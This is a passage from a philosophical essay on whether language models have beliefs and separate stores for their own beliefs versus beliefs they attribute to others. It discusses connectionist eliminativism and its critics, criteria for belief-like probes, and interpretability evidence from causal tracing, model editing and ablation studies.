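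Ramsey and colleagues illustrate discreteness with Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. They illustrate causal role with Inspector Clouseau. A butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough for this conclusion. We ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one he used, and that he could have known for months that the hotel was closed without using that belief in his reasoning that day.

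Older psychological models of memory fit these assumptions. In a semantic network, for example, every stored proposition has its own node with labelled links to the relevant concepts. Deleting a node removes only its proposition, and it makes sense to ask whether a particular search activated a given node.

The threat comes from networks that spread information widely over their weights, whose hidden units have no natural interpretation as symbols, and whose builders offer them as theories of cognition itself rather than as accounts of how the brain implements some other theory. The last condition works differently for a language model, because the network is the system under study, not a theory of something else. Someone could still say that the weights merely implement a higher-level system with discrete beliefs, but they would have to show that such a system exists.

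### Sixteen propositions, then seventeen

To illustrate the problem, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify sixteen propositions as true or false. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. In the usual form for such networks, it computes

hⱼ = σ(Σ wᵢⱼxᵢ + bⱼ) for each hidden unit j

y = σ(Σ vⱼhⱼ + c)

where x is the coded proposition, w and v are weights, b and c are offsets known as biases, and σ is the same function as in a linear probe. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 64 + 4 weights and five biases, or 73 adjustable numbers in all.

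The first eight digits of each code stand for the animal and the other eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. Ten of the propositions are true, such as "Fish have gills", and six are false, such as "Cats have fins". Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which weren't in the training set.

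Network A therefore stores the information that dogs have fur, but not in any particular unit or weight. Each answer depends on many weights, each of which helps to produce many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition played a causal role in a given computation. If human memory works like this, there is no fact about which belief Clouseau used in his inference.

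Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, anyone could point to the node for the added belief. Networks A and B differ in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues say that none of these differences corresponds to the added belief. Other networks that store "dogs have fur" would differ in still other ways, so the networks with that belief have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe. By contrast, we ordinarily treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural grouping that can figure in psychological laws.

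The published codes make Network B a poor example, however. The codes for all seven properties in the original sixteen propositions begin with 00, while the code for "have eggs" begins with 11. Two input units are therefore off for all the original propositions and on for "Fish have eggs", so the eight weights from these units to the hidden layer affect the output only when the proposition is about eggs. Someone could reset those weights so that "Fish have eggs" produced the same four hidden values as "Fish have fleas", which the network classifies as false, without changing the other sixteen answers. Network B can thus lose a single belief, much as Henry did. This depends on a quirk of the coding, and a proposition built from familiar parts would be harder to remove, but the question of where the network stores the seventeenth proposition has at least a partial answer.

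### The objections they anticipated

Ramsey and colleagues consider whether such networks store propositions discretely in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across memory, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence alone. They admit that they can't rule out a hidden code of this kind and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They put the burden of proof on their critics. That was reasonable in 1990, but it makes their conclusion depend on what people find inside networks.

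Some critics suggested that the belief that dogs have fur is the activation pattern over the four hidden units when the network processes that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time and loses it when the next input arrives. Others suggested that the belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. A disposition does last, but in Network A the same weights underlie all such dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues see no way for one to be active while another is inactive.

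Their reply about activation patterns doesn't carry over to the colour of Anna's cup, because the vectors over "red" and "blue" both persist while a transformer processes the rest of the text. Clouseau's case also becomes testable if the prompt contains the sentences about the hotel and the train. A researcher could stop later positions from attending to each sentence in turn and check whether the model still concludes that the butler is lying. If it does without the hotel sentence but not without the train sentence, it was relying on the train sentence. The argument from distributed storage remains most serious for facts that a model learned in training, because the weights that store them are also used for many other things.

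### Whether distributed contents can act separately

The central step in the argument is an inference from shared storage to shared activity. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, take Ramsey, Stich and Garon to assume that if the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, then so is everything else they encode. Forster and Saidel's counterexample is a network that Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes as a very simple distributed network to which a single representation can be added or from which one can be deleted.

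Ramsey objected that no feature of Forster and Saidel's network is both causally discrete and truly distributed. The same objection would apply to the eight egg weights in Network B, which are discrete only because they serve a single property. But he was more inclined to agree with Forster and Saidel about whether people who share a belief form a natural grouping, and he revised what he and his colleagues had said about it.

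Ramsey's dilemma may be a fair criticism of their particular network, but it doesn't hold in general. Suppose two units carry two contents, p with strength α and q with strength β, as follows:

unit 1 = α + β

unit 2 = α − β

Suppose one unit has the value α + β and another has the value α − β, where α encodes p and β encodes q. Each unit carries both contents, so the storage is fully distributed. A later unit that adds the two values gets 2α and responds only to p, while one that subtracts the second from the first gets 2β and responds only to q. In a computation that uses only the sum, p is active and q is idle, although both are stored in the same two units. A researcher could also change α without changing β by adding the same amount to both units.

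The sum and the difference are discrete, as Ramsey could point out. But this means that a content can be discrete without having its own units, and he and his colleagues had conceded that this kind of hidden code would damage their argument. The example shows only that such a code is possible. Directions in real networks usually overlap, so measurements are needed to tell whether the separation there is clean enough.

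### Whether common sense cares about storage

Egan and Radu Bogdan reply differently, denying that the everyday concept of belief implies anything about how beliefs are stored. Egan grants that something like propositional modularity is part of common sense, though she slightly qualifies the claim that beliefs are discrete. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something, so beliefs are seldom gained or lost entirely on their own. Her main objection is to the inference from "no discrete part of the network represents the proposition" to "its representation plays no causal role". The second claim follows from the first only if a representation needs its own discrete part of the network to cause anything, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon never argue that it does.

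Egan adds that something can be discrete in one science without matching a discrete item in the science below it. Her example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which she says has a distinct role in genetics but may have none in biochemistry. The example is a poor one, because biochemists traced the disease to a change in a single amino acid of haemoglobin in the 1950s. But her general point doesn't depend on it, since a recession can cause a bank to fail even though no single part of the economy is the recession.

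According to minimalism, the common-sense view is that beliefs are internal states with contents and causal powers, with no assumption about how the brain realises them. Children attribute beliefs competently by age six or seven, though there is no evidence that they have views about cognitive architecture. Minimalism still excludes some systems. A robot that Martian scientists operated by remote control could behave exactly like a person and have no beliefs, because its behaviour wouldn't come from internal states of its own.

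In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan presents a similar point as a dilemma. If propositional modularity means only that some architecture or other implements beliefs, then common sense accepts it, but no discovery about networks could refute it. If it means that the architecture itself has discrete, interpretable parts, networks might refute it, but there is no good evidence that common sense accepted it. In one of his examples, someone attributes the belief that the sand is hot to a friend, a small child or a chimp without supposing that they have the same concepts or draw the same inferences, so it is hard to see how the attribution could describe one kind of structure in all their heads.

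Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, questions whether people ordinarily think of beliefs as basically discrete. He thinks they individuate beliefs partly by their connections to other beliefs, which still leaves room for some discreteness. One of Stich's own examples, which he recalls in *Replies to Critics*, supports this. Mrs T was deeply shocked by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901. In old age, when she was losing her memory, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated but not whether assassinated people die. Stich thinks people would ordinarily no longer credit her with the belief that McKinley was assassinated. If he is right, a perfectly preserved entry in memory isn't sufficient for belief once its connections to other beliefs are gone.

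These replies succeed against eliminativism. Everyday talk about belief doesn't seem to require each belief to be stored separately, and Stich later accepted that flourishing branches of psychology appear to rely on beliefs and their ordinary contents, although he wanted more careful analysis before being sure. But according to these replies, having beliefs requires little of a system's internal structure, so they can't show that a network has any particular structure. Someone who wants to change only what a model believes about the cup still needs to know whether anything inside the model corresponds to that belief alone.

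### Davies on common causes

The philosopher Martin Davies thinks that common sense does place one requirement on inner structure. Egan describes his argument in order to reject it. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that Oscar is unmarried and that Elmer is unmarried. Davies holds that both inferences come from mastery of the concept of a bachelor, and that a single inner state should explain both. He calls a process causally systematic, relative to a pattern in its inputs and outputs, if one mechanism explains every case that fits the pattern. The mechanism must take the system from input to output in those cases, not merely be involved along the way.

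Davies's idea, which derives from the work of Gareth Evans, also gives an account of tacit knowledge. Speakers who can't state a rule of grammar may still know it tacitly, on this account, if a single state in them is responsible for how they handle all the sentences that the rule covers. A speaker who had memorised each sentence separately could behave in the same way without knowing the rule.

Davies concludes that distributed networks typically fail this condition, and that people therefore aren't thinkers if their minds are such networks. He relies on the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's observation that a distributed network may represent coffee slightly differently in a cup, in a jar and with sugar. These representations have a family resemblance but no exact common part. Egan replies that common sense includes no view about the mechanisms behind a concept, and she seems right about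 that.

Davies's condition is still worth keeping as a definition of structure. It doesn't require anything to be stored in a separate place, yet it is stricter than the functional criterion, because two systems can behave alike and differ in whether their behaviour has a common cause. The question about routing is whether a model meets this condition. A model may answer correctly about Anna's cup, Ben's hat and Ptolemy's Sun because one mechanism retrieves what the named person believes, or because it has learned a separate shortcut for each kind of text. Only the single mechanism would be causally systematic with respect to the difference between facts and attributed beliefs. Smolensky's coffee example suggests that the condition could be relaxed to let the mechanism vary a little between cases, provided that what the cases share produces the answers.

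### From single beliefs to boxes

Network A provides no direct evidence about belief boxes, because it has only one way of holding a content. It classifies propositions as true or false, but it doesn't suppose them or attribute them to anyone as beliefs. Egan notes that connectionist models have no built-in distinction between a belief's content and the thinker's relation to it. The belief box concerns that relation, but Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument is almost entirely about content.

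The two can come apart in both directions. Suppose someone adds a seventeenth input unit to Network A, which is on when the question is what Anna thinks and off when it is what is true. After training on Anna's opinions as well as the facts, each hidden unit computes

hⱼ = σ(Σ wᵢⱼxᵢ + uⱼs + bⱼ)

where s is the new input and u₁ to u₄ are its four weights. The propositions are as thoroughly mixed together as before. But if a researcher sets the four u weights to zero, the network will answer every question about Anna as though it were about the facts, while its answers about the facts stay the same. The difference between the boxes depends on four identifiable numbers, although no single belief has a place of its own. The example is artificial in that the input announces which box the question concerns. A transformer has to work that out from the text.

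Conversely, a semantic network could have one node for "the cup is red" and another for "Anna believes the cup is blue". Each proposition has its own node, but the network stores facts and attributed beliefs in the same way. Any block on inferring the cup's colour from Anna's belief would come from the rules that operate on the nodes. Finding a separate part for each belief therefore wouldn't establish that a network has a belief box, and failing to find separate parts wouldn't rule one out.

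Two of Ramsey, Stich and Garon's requirements carry over from single beliefs to boxes. The first, illustrated by Clouseau's case, is that one belief can be active while another is idle. For boxes, this has to hold for whole classes of content. When a model says what colour the cup is, its own belief about the cup should be active and the belief it attributes to Anna should be idle, even if both are in the same vectors. The second requirement is generality. Ramsey, Stich and Garon complained that the networks that store "dogs have fur" have nothing in common except the answers they give. The same complaint applies if a researcher finds what separates "red" from "blue" in Anna's story but needs a different set of directions for Ben's hat and another for Clouseau's hotel. Whatever separates the contents counts as the boundary of a box only if it also works for stories that the researcher didn't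 use to find it.

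## Criteria that ask for both a representation and a role

A researcher can combine the structural and functional criteria by looking for a representation inside the network and then requiring it to play the role of a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the most detailed version of this approach for language models. They start with a candidate representation and a way of decoding it, such as a probe, and call the representation belief-like to the degree that it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

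### Why not read beliefs off choices?

Decision theory offers a way to identify a person's beliefs without examining her internal states. Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and others proved representation theorems, which show that if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, one can infer her degrees of belief and her desires from them. For instance, someone who would rather get a dollar if P is true than if Q is true presumably thinks P is more likely.

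Payment can also elicit an exact number. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who announces probability x for P receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if P is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real degree of belief is p, she expects to receive

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)[1 − x²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

This is highest when x = p, so she does best by announcing what she really believes.

The calculation assumes that she wants the money. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that it isn't clear whether language models have preferences at all. If a model hands over the blue cup when a user asks for the red one, it may be wrong about the colour or it may not be trying to help, and we can't tell which from a single choice. A representation theorem requires a large and consistent pattern of choices to separate beliefs from desires, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein have doubts about behavioural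 evidence.

Choices may be more informative than some have feared. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) asks models to choose between two options that differ in several graded attributes. It uses these choices to study what drives a model's decisions, and compares the results with the attribute the model names as most important. But the weight a model gives to an attribute such as price is closer to a preference than to a belief about the world.

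### Accuracy and coherence

The accuracy criterion requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since someone could train a model on lies. They rejected this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after being trained on most of the good text on the internet.

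A test of accuracy has to use settled facts. On these, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, on statements like "Penguins can fly" but no negations, and the probes scored well. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. This happened even when they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences, so the probes had not learnt to detect truth.

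Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If P(A) is the degree of belief that a probe reads for A, then

P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

should hold at least approximately, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Herrmann and Levinstein also require the representation to be rich, which means that the same method must work for "and", "not" and other logical combinations.

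Coherence doesn't need an answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's degrees of belief in "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. Burns and colleagues used this kind of constraint to train a probe without telling it which statements were true. Herrmann and Levinstein found the resulting probe fragile, and they think the reason is that too many things besides belief are coherent. One of their examples is truth at some other possible world w. Let

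V(A) = 1 if A is true at w, and 0 otherwise

V satisfies both conditions above, even if the cup is blue at w and Paris is in Italy. Anna's opinions would satisfy them too if she were consistent and had a view on everything. A coherent reading could therefore describe her beliefs instead of the model's.

Neither requirement depends on how the network stores information, and a researcher could apply both to the answers a model gives. They are closer to the functional criterion than to the structural one, but they cover only part of a belief's role, since two readings can agree without the model having inferred one from the other.

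### Uniformity and use

The structural requirement, uniformity, is that the same decoding method has to work across subjects. A probe trained on the locations of cities should also read the model's beliefs about the sizes of numbers. If the model used one direction for both subjects but reversed its sign for numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as a different decoding scheme. They admit that uniformity goes against the spirit of theories in which belief needs no inner representation.

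They defend the uniformity requirement on practical grounds, arguing that researchers gain little by saying a model has a representation of truth if they can't predict where to look for the next belief. This makes uniformity depend on the available methods. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically complex sentences worked better in later layers. With a theory for predicting which layer to read for each sentence, researchers could turn this apparent lack of uniformity into a uniform scheme. The same network could therefore fail the requirement today and meet it in ten years without any change to its weights. That is acceptable for a measurement standard, but awkward for a criterion meant to establish what structure the network has.

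The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Marks and Tegmark also found that the truth direction seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that not every model has a consistent truth direction, but that more capable models have stronger ones. Uniformity isn't enough by itself, because a direction that marks whether a sentence contains "not" could work equally well for cities and numbers and have nothing to do with belief.

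The fourth requirement, use, is functional. The model must tend to use the representation in a role appropriate for belief when computing its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it used the representation as a belief.

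An accurate probe can fail this requirement. Goldstein and Levinstein give an example in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), using a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues' probes identified from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a powerful probe could do this even if the network represented only the list of moves, because the probe might learn the rules and compute the board from the moves. Li and colleagues ruled this out by editing the activations for a square and finding that the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

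It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation of a belief than whether it uses one of a game board or a grammatical feature. If a researcher changes a model's internal representation of "these" from plural to singular after it reads "I ate these", "apple" should become more likely than "apples". But the expected effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goal. A model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive both benefit from true beliefs, but they will use them to say different things.

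Retraction gives a more specific test. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that steering a model's internal representation of whether its answer is correct changes whether it retracts the answer. Withdrawing a claim one no longer believes is a recognisable part of belief's role. The paper also reports that models tend to represent the answers they keep as correct and the ones they retract as incorrect, even when the facts differ. An accuracy test on those answers would count some readings as mistakes even though they match the model's behaviour. This is why Herrmann and Levinstein restrict accuracy to questions that the model should get right.

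The four requirements don't include belief updating. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the standard Bayesian rule, under which new degrees of belief equal the old ones conditional on the evidence, but they don't require models to follow it because they think both the philosophy and the techniques are too unsettled. A model could therefore satisfy all four requirements and still treat the cup as red after reading that somebody has painted it green. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more demanding standard from theories of consciousness, which requires a general system that forms beliefs, selects actions and revises the beliefs by monitoring them.

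### Testing the four requirements together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, apply all four requirements to transformers that generate text. They train linear probes on the residual stream and on the outputs of single attention heads. Their probes are "controlled", to guard against a probe learning the task itself rather than detecting what the model represents. A common control is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its score on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

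Large models did well on accuracy, with strong sensitivity to truth. They also met the use requirement, since steering activations along the probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was only moderate across models. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it with calibrated probes, whose probabilities should match how often they are right, and by testing probes on datasets other than those they were trained on. Uniformity depended on the probes' training data, and training on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains.

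The results were particularly encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard take them to support the view that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard theories, including minimal functionalism. This is stronger support than a high probe score would be, but a direction learnt from diverse data may be either the model's one marker of truth or a compromise that works well enough for several markers. Steering also shows that a direction affects behaviour, but Herrmann and Levinstein want the effect to be the one that a change of belief would have. Pushing a model towards "false" might make it more likely to output the word "false" without changing its choice of umbrella.

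Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to the strategy of matching internal states to categories like belief. They consider these methods too fragile and want to ground interpretability in behaviour. Moderate coherence gives their objection some support, but the use requirement already ties the representation to behaviour.

### Chalmers's thought log

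Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements cover only belief. Chalmers wants interpretability to recover a system's other attitudes too, and he calls this programme propositional interpretability. Its central challenge is thought logging, which means building a system that lists another system's important attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

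Chalmers thinks most theories of mental content rely on two kinds of principle. Information principles treat a state as representing whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. Use principles treat it as representing whatever it guides later processing and behaviour towards. The accuracy and use criteria roughly correspond to these principles, so combining them has a precedent in the theory of content. But a log must also record which attitude the system takes, and Chalmers finds that current methods are poor at identifying this.

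Causal tracing, for example, finds the activations that matter most when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in". Researchers can then edit the model so that it answers "Rome". The edited model also advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as it should if its belief has changed. But given "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". The method also has no obvious way to distinguish a belief from a goal. Probes have a similar limitation because training them requires labels. Researchers can label a statement as true or false, but they seldom have independent information about a model's goals.

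Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a long list of features without using labels, might find features for attitudes. Chalmers thinks this is possible but not yet clear from published work. Researchers would still have to link each attitude to its content. For example, a log that listed "Anna", "believes", "blue" and "red" as active features would not show who believes what.

Even a perfect log might not show where the boxes are. In the format that Chalmers takes from David Lewis, an entry gives the attitude, its degree, the time and the proposition. For Anna's story it would contain

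Judge: the cup is red

Judge: Anna believes that the cup is blue

Anna's belief appears inside the proposition, and the attitude is the same in both lines. The log would be correct whether the model kept a separate store for Anna, tagged each colour, or relied on routing.

### Whether a truth representation is a belief

Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish having representations from having beliefs and desires. They argue that language models meet five conditions from theories of representation: the models' internal states carry information, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process, namely training. In one study of structure, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples that matched shades of red with their numerical colour codes. Although GPT-3 had learnt only from text, it could then predict the codes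 for shades of blue.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs, because nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they may make the rich plans that belief and desire involve, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider this evidence decisive. This matters for the belief box because, if a model has no stable goals, a representation of truth can guide what it says but can't combine with desires to produce action.

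Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, add a condition that no probe could test, which is that a state counts as a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. If someone who isn't the head chef at a French restaurant believes that they are, the belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining it. A model that has only learnt to predict text has no states that meet this condition. Its states are correct if they help to predict the next word, even when they form an accurate model of the world. Later training that rewards truthful answers can change the standard and so give the model beliefs.

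On this view, the same truth direction could represent beliefs in one model but not in another, because the models were trained differently. Herrmann and Levinstein would probably find this unhelpful for measurement. The idea still applies well to Anna. If the model represents her as believing that the cup is blue, this is correct as long as she believes it, whatever the colour of the cup. The same content in the model's own belief box would be a mistake if the cup were not blue.

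### One reading for two believers

Let T(s) be a probe's reading of how true the model takes a sentence s to be. Suppose that it meets all four requirements and gives these values after the model has read Anna's story:

T(the cup is red) ≈ 1

T(the cup is blue) ≈ 0

T(Anna believes the cup is blue) ≈ 1

All three are right, but like the entries in the log, they don't show whether anything distinguishes "the cup is blue", as Anna's belief, from "the cup is red".

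Many probes add to the difficulty by reading the activation at the last token of a statement. In "Anna believes the cup is blue", the word "blue" ends both the whole sentence and the clause "the cup is blue". If the story has established that the cup is not blue but Anna believes it is, the sentence is true and the clause is false, yet T gives one number for both. If the number is high, T is scoring the whole sentence and not the clause. If it is low, T is scoring the clause and gets the sentence wrong.

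A researcher therefore needs another reading, A(s), for what Anna believes, and has to compare it with T in stories where she is mistaken. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes a similar experiment. For every attention head in Mistral-7B, a small open model, the experimenters trained one linear probe for what a story's protagonist believes and another for what an all-knowing observer would believe. The observer probes were accurate on many heads. The protagonist probes did no better than a baseline on most heads, but exceeded 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers. On some heads, a single probe could read both beliefs at once.

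The observer's belief is only a stand-in for the model's own, because a model could represent what an all-knowing character would think without treating it as true. The readings may also be unstable. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found that models' representations of mental states were brittle when the prompt varied, although targeted edits to the activations could correct wrong inferences about what someone believes.

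Researchers could apply the four requirements to A as well as to T, checking A's accuracy against Anna's opinions instead of the facts, and its uniformity across characters. But A could meet all four and still influence what the model says about the cup itself. The use requirement is that a representation must affect the output in the right way, and none of the four forbids it from having other effects. Quarantining an attributed belief means preventing those other effects.

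## Boxes as separate components of the network

The strictest version of the structural criterion requires a separate component for each box, such as a group of layers, heads or weights. Researchers usually find out what a component does by ablation. They disable it, for instance by setting its output to zero, and see which abilities the model loses.

A single ablation would be weak evidence in Anna's case. Suppose that disabling five attention heads makes the model wrongly answer "red" when asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is, while it still answers correctly about the cup itself. Those heads might hold Anna's belief. But the question about Anna may just be harder, so damage almost anywhere could affect it first. Sternberg's test would give much better evidence, because it also requires that disabling some other heads impair the answer about the cup but not the answer about Anna.

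The experiment also needs controls. Disabling the same number of random heads should do much less damage, and the model should keep abilities unrelated to belief, such as copying out a sentence. The pattern should also recur with Ben's hat. Stories in which the character is right provide another control. If Anna has seen that the cup is red, a model that has lost its record of her beliefs can still answer correctly from the facts. Losing an Anna box should therefore make the model's answers worse when she is mistaken but not when she is right.

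### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Causal tracing, the method behind the relocated Eiffel Tower, restores information instead of removing it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe the procedure. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and saves the activations. In their example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter then adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which cuts the probability to 0.001, and runs the model again with a saved activation v copied back in. The tracing effect of v is

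P(Seattle | noise, v restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

A large effect means that v carries enough information about the fact to correct the answer. In practice, experimenters restore activations from several adjacent layers at once, often five or ten, so the method locates the information only roughly.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts in the feed-forward weights of early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They also built an editing method, ROME, which adds a correction of the form abᵀ, for two vectors a and b, to a single feed-forward matrix in those layers. The edits changed the model's answers about the subject, which seemed to confirm the location.

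Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best where the tracing effect is large, as they should if tracing shows where to intervene. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, states correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and its successor edit. They then edited each fact at several layers and measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

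ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing also predicted little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than 3.2 percentage points of the rest.

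They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that some happen to store it. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. A successful edit therefore shows where someone can change the output, which may not be where tracing finds the information in the activations. If a researcher edits layer 6 and the model then says that Anna thinks the cup is green, this doesn't show that the model had stored Anna's belief in layer 6.

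*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports a similar result for attention heads and for a property closer to belief. Earlier work had located truthfulness in certain heads. With a simple steering rule, steering these heads gave very different results from steering 16 heads chosen at random. But when the experimenters searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random heads often did just as well, and editing the chosen heads worked about as well as retraining the whole model. An edit can therefore succeed at a place with no special connection to truth. Evidence for a belief component also has to show that interventions elsewhere fail, which ablation can do with the right controls.

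### Weights that theory-of-mind tasks depend on

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the individual weights that matter most when a model reasons about what people think. They estimated the importance of weight i as

Hᵢᵢ ≈ (1/n) Σₖ gₖᵢ²

where gₖᵢ is how steeply the model's error on training example k changes with that weight. From the highest-scoring weights in each matrix they removed any that also scored highly on ordinary web text. They then replaced the remaining weights with the average of the others in the same matrix, so strictly they overwrote the weights and didn't delete them.

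The initial selection contained between 0.0002% and 0.005% of the weights, depending on the model. For Llama-3-8B it was 0.003%, or at most about 240,000 weights. Overwriting the selected weights lowered the average score on false belief tasks and their controls in all 14 models that use rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order. Overwriting the same number of random weights had almost no effect. Wu and colleagues reported the selection size that did the most damage to each model, so the drops probably make the method look somewhat more effective than it is.

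Half of the tasks involve unexpected contents. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If she doesn't look inside, she should think it contains chocolate, and if she opens it, she should know it contains popcorn. The scores below are percentages from before and after the change.

| Model | All tasks | Sam is mistaken | Sam opens the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.7 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 | 42.0 → 50.0 |
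| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.8 → 51.7 | 87.5 → 96.0 | 41.0 → 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 → 43.4 | 55.0 → 25.0 | 80.0 → 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.3 → 38.1 | 18.5 → 54.5 | 58.0 → 45.5 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8 → 63.4 | 74.0 → 73.0 | 50.5 → 41.0 |

On these two versions of the story, Llama-3-8B behaved as if it had lost a box for Sam's beliefs and was answering from the facts alone. But its scores also fell on other controls, such as stories in which someone tells the character the truth. By contrast, the instruction-tuned version of the model got better when Sam was mistaken and much worse when she had looked in the bag, even though the facts alone would have given it the right answer there. In four of the 14 models, the score for a mistaken Sam went up, which is hard to describe as the removal of a store of attributed beliefs.

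The side effects suggest a different explanation. Most of the altered models did worse at repeating long passages word for word and on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Wu and colleagues call the harm to ordinary text prediction marginal, although Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.14 to 7.46. They traced the damage to the matrices that produce queries and keys. Rotary encoding rotates these query and key vectors by an angle that depends on a word's position, and the selected weights cluster where the resulting signal is strongest.

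Many attention heads also direct spare attention to the first token of a text. In the altered Llama-3-8B, the keys for this token aligned less closely with the queries, and more than 30% of the targets of spare attention in layer 10 shifted. Heads that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas. Jamba, which doesn't use rotary encoding, had no set of weights whose removal lowered its average score.

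A journal version of the study appeared in August 2025. The announcement from Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work, describes the patterns as what models use to form internal "beliefs". The results support a more modest claim. The weights seem to belong to a mechanism that both boxes would share, because a model that can no longer keep track of positions in a text will struggle to match colours with names, which it needs to do for the cup as well as for Anna.

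Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *On Emergent Social World Models* by searching neurons' outputs instead of weights. They borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find brain regions. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks, only one of which required reasoning about a mind, and selected the units whose activity differed most between the two, up to 1% of all units. One of the comparison tasks concerns out-of-date photographs and timetables, which also misrepresent the world but aren't beliefs. They then set the selected units to zero. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of units that hardly distinguished the tasks.

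Scores fell on theory-of-mind tasks and on understanding irony, hints and other implied meanings. On the scale of Tsvilodub and colleagues' statistical model, theory-of-mind performance dropped by 0.25, only 0.06 more than it did from zeroing the control units. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from disabling that many units, regardless of which ones. Performance on entity tracking, which means following what happens to objects through a text, fell about as much as performance on theory of mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the tasks share mechanisms for entity tracking.

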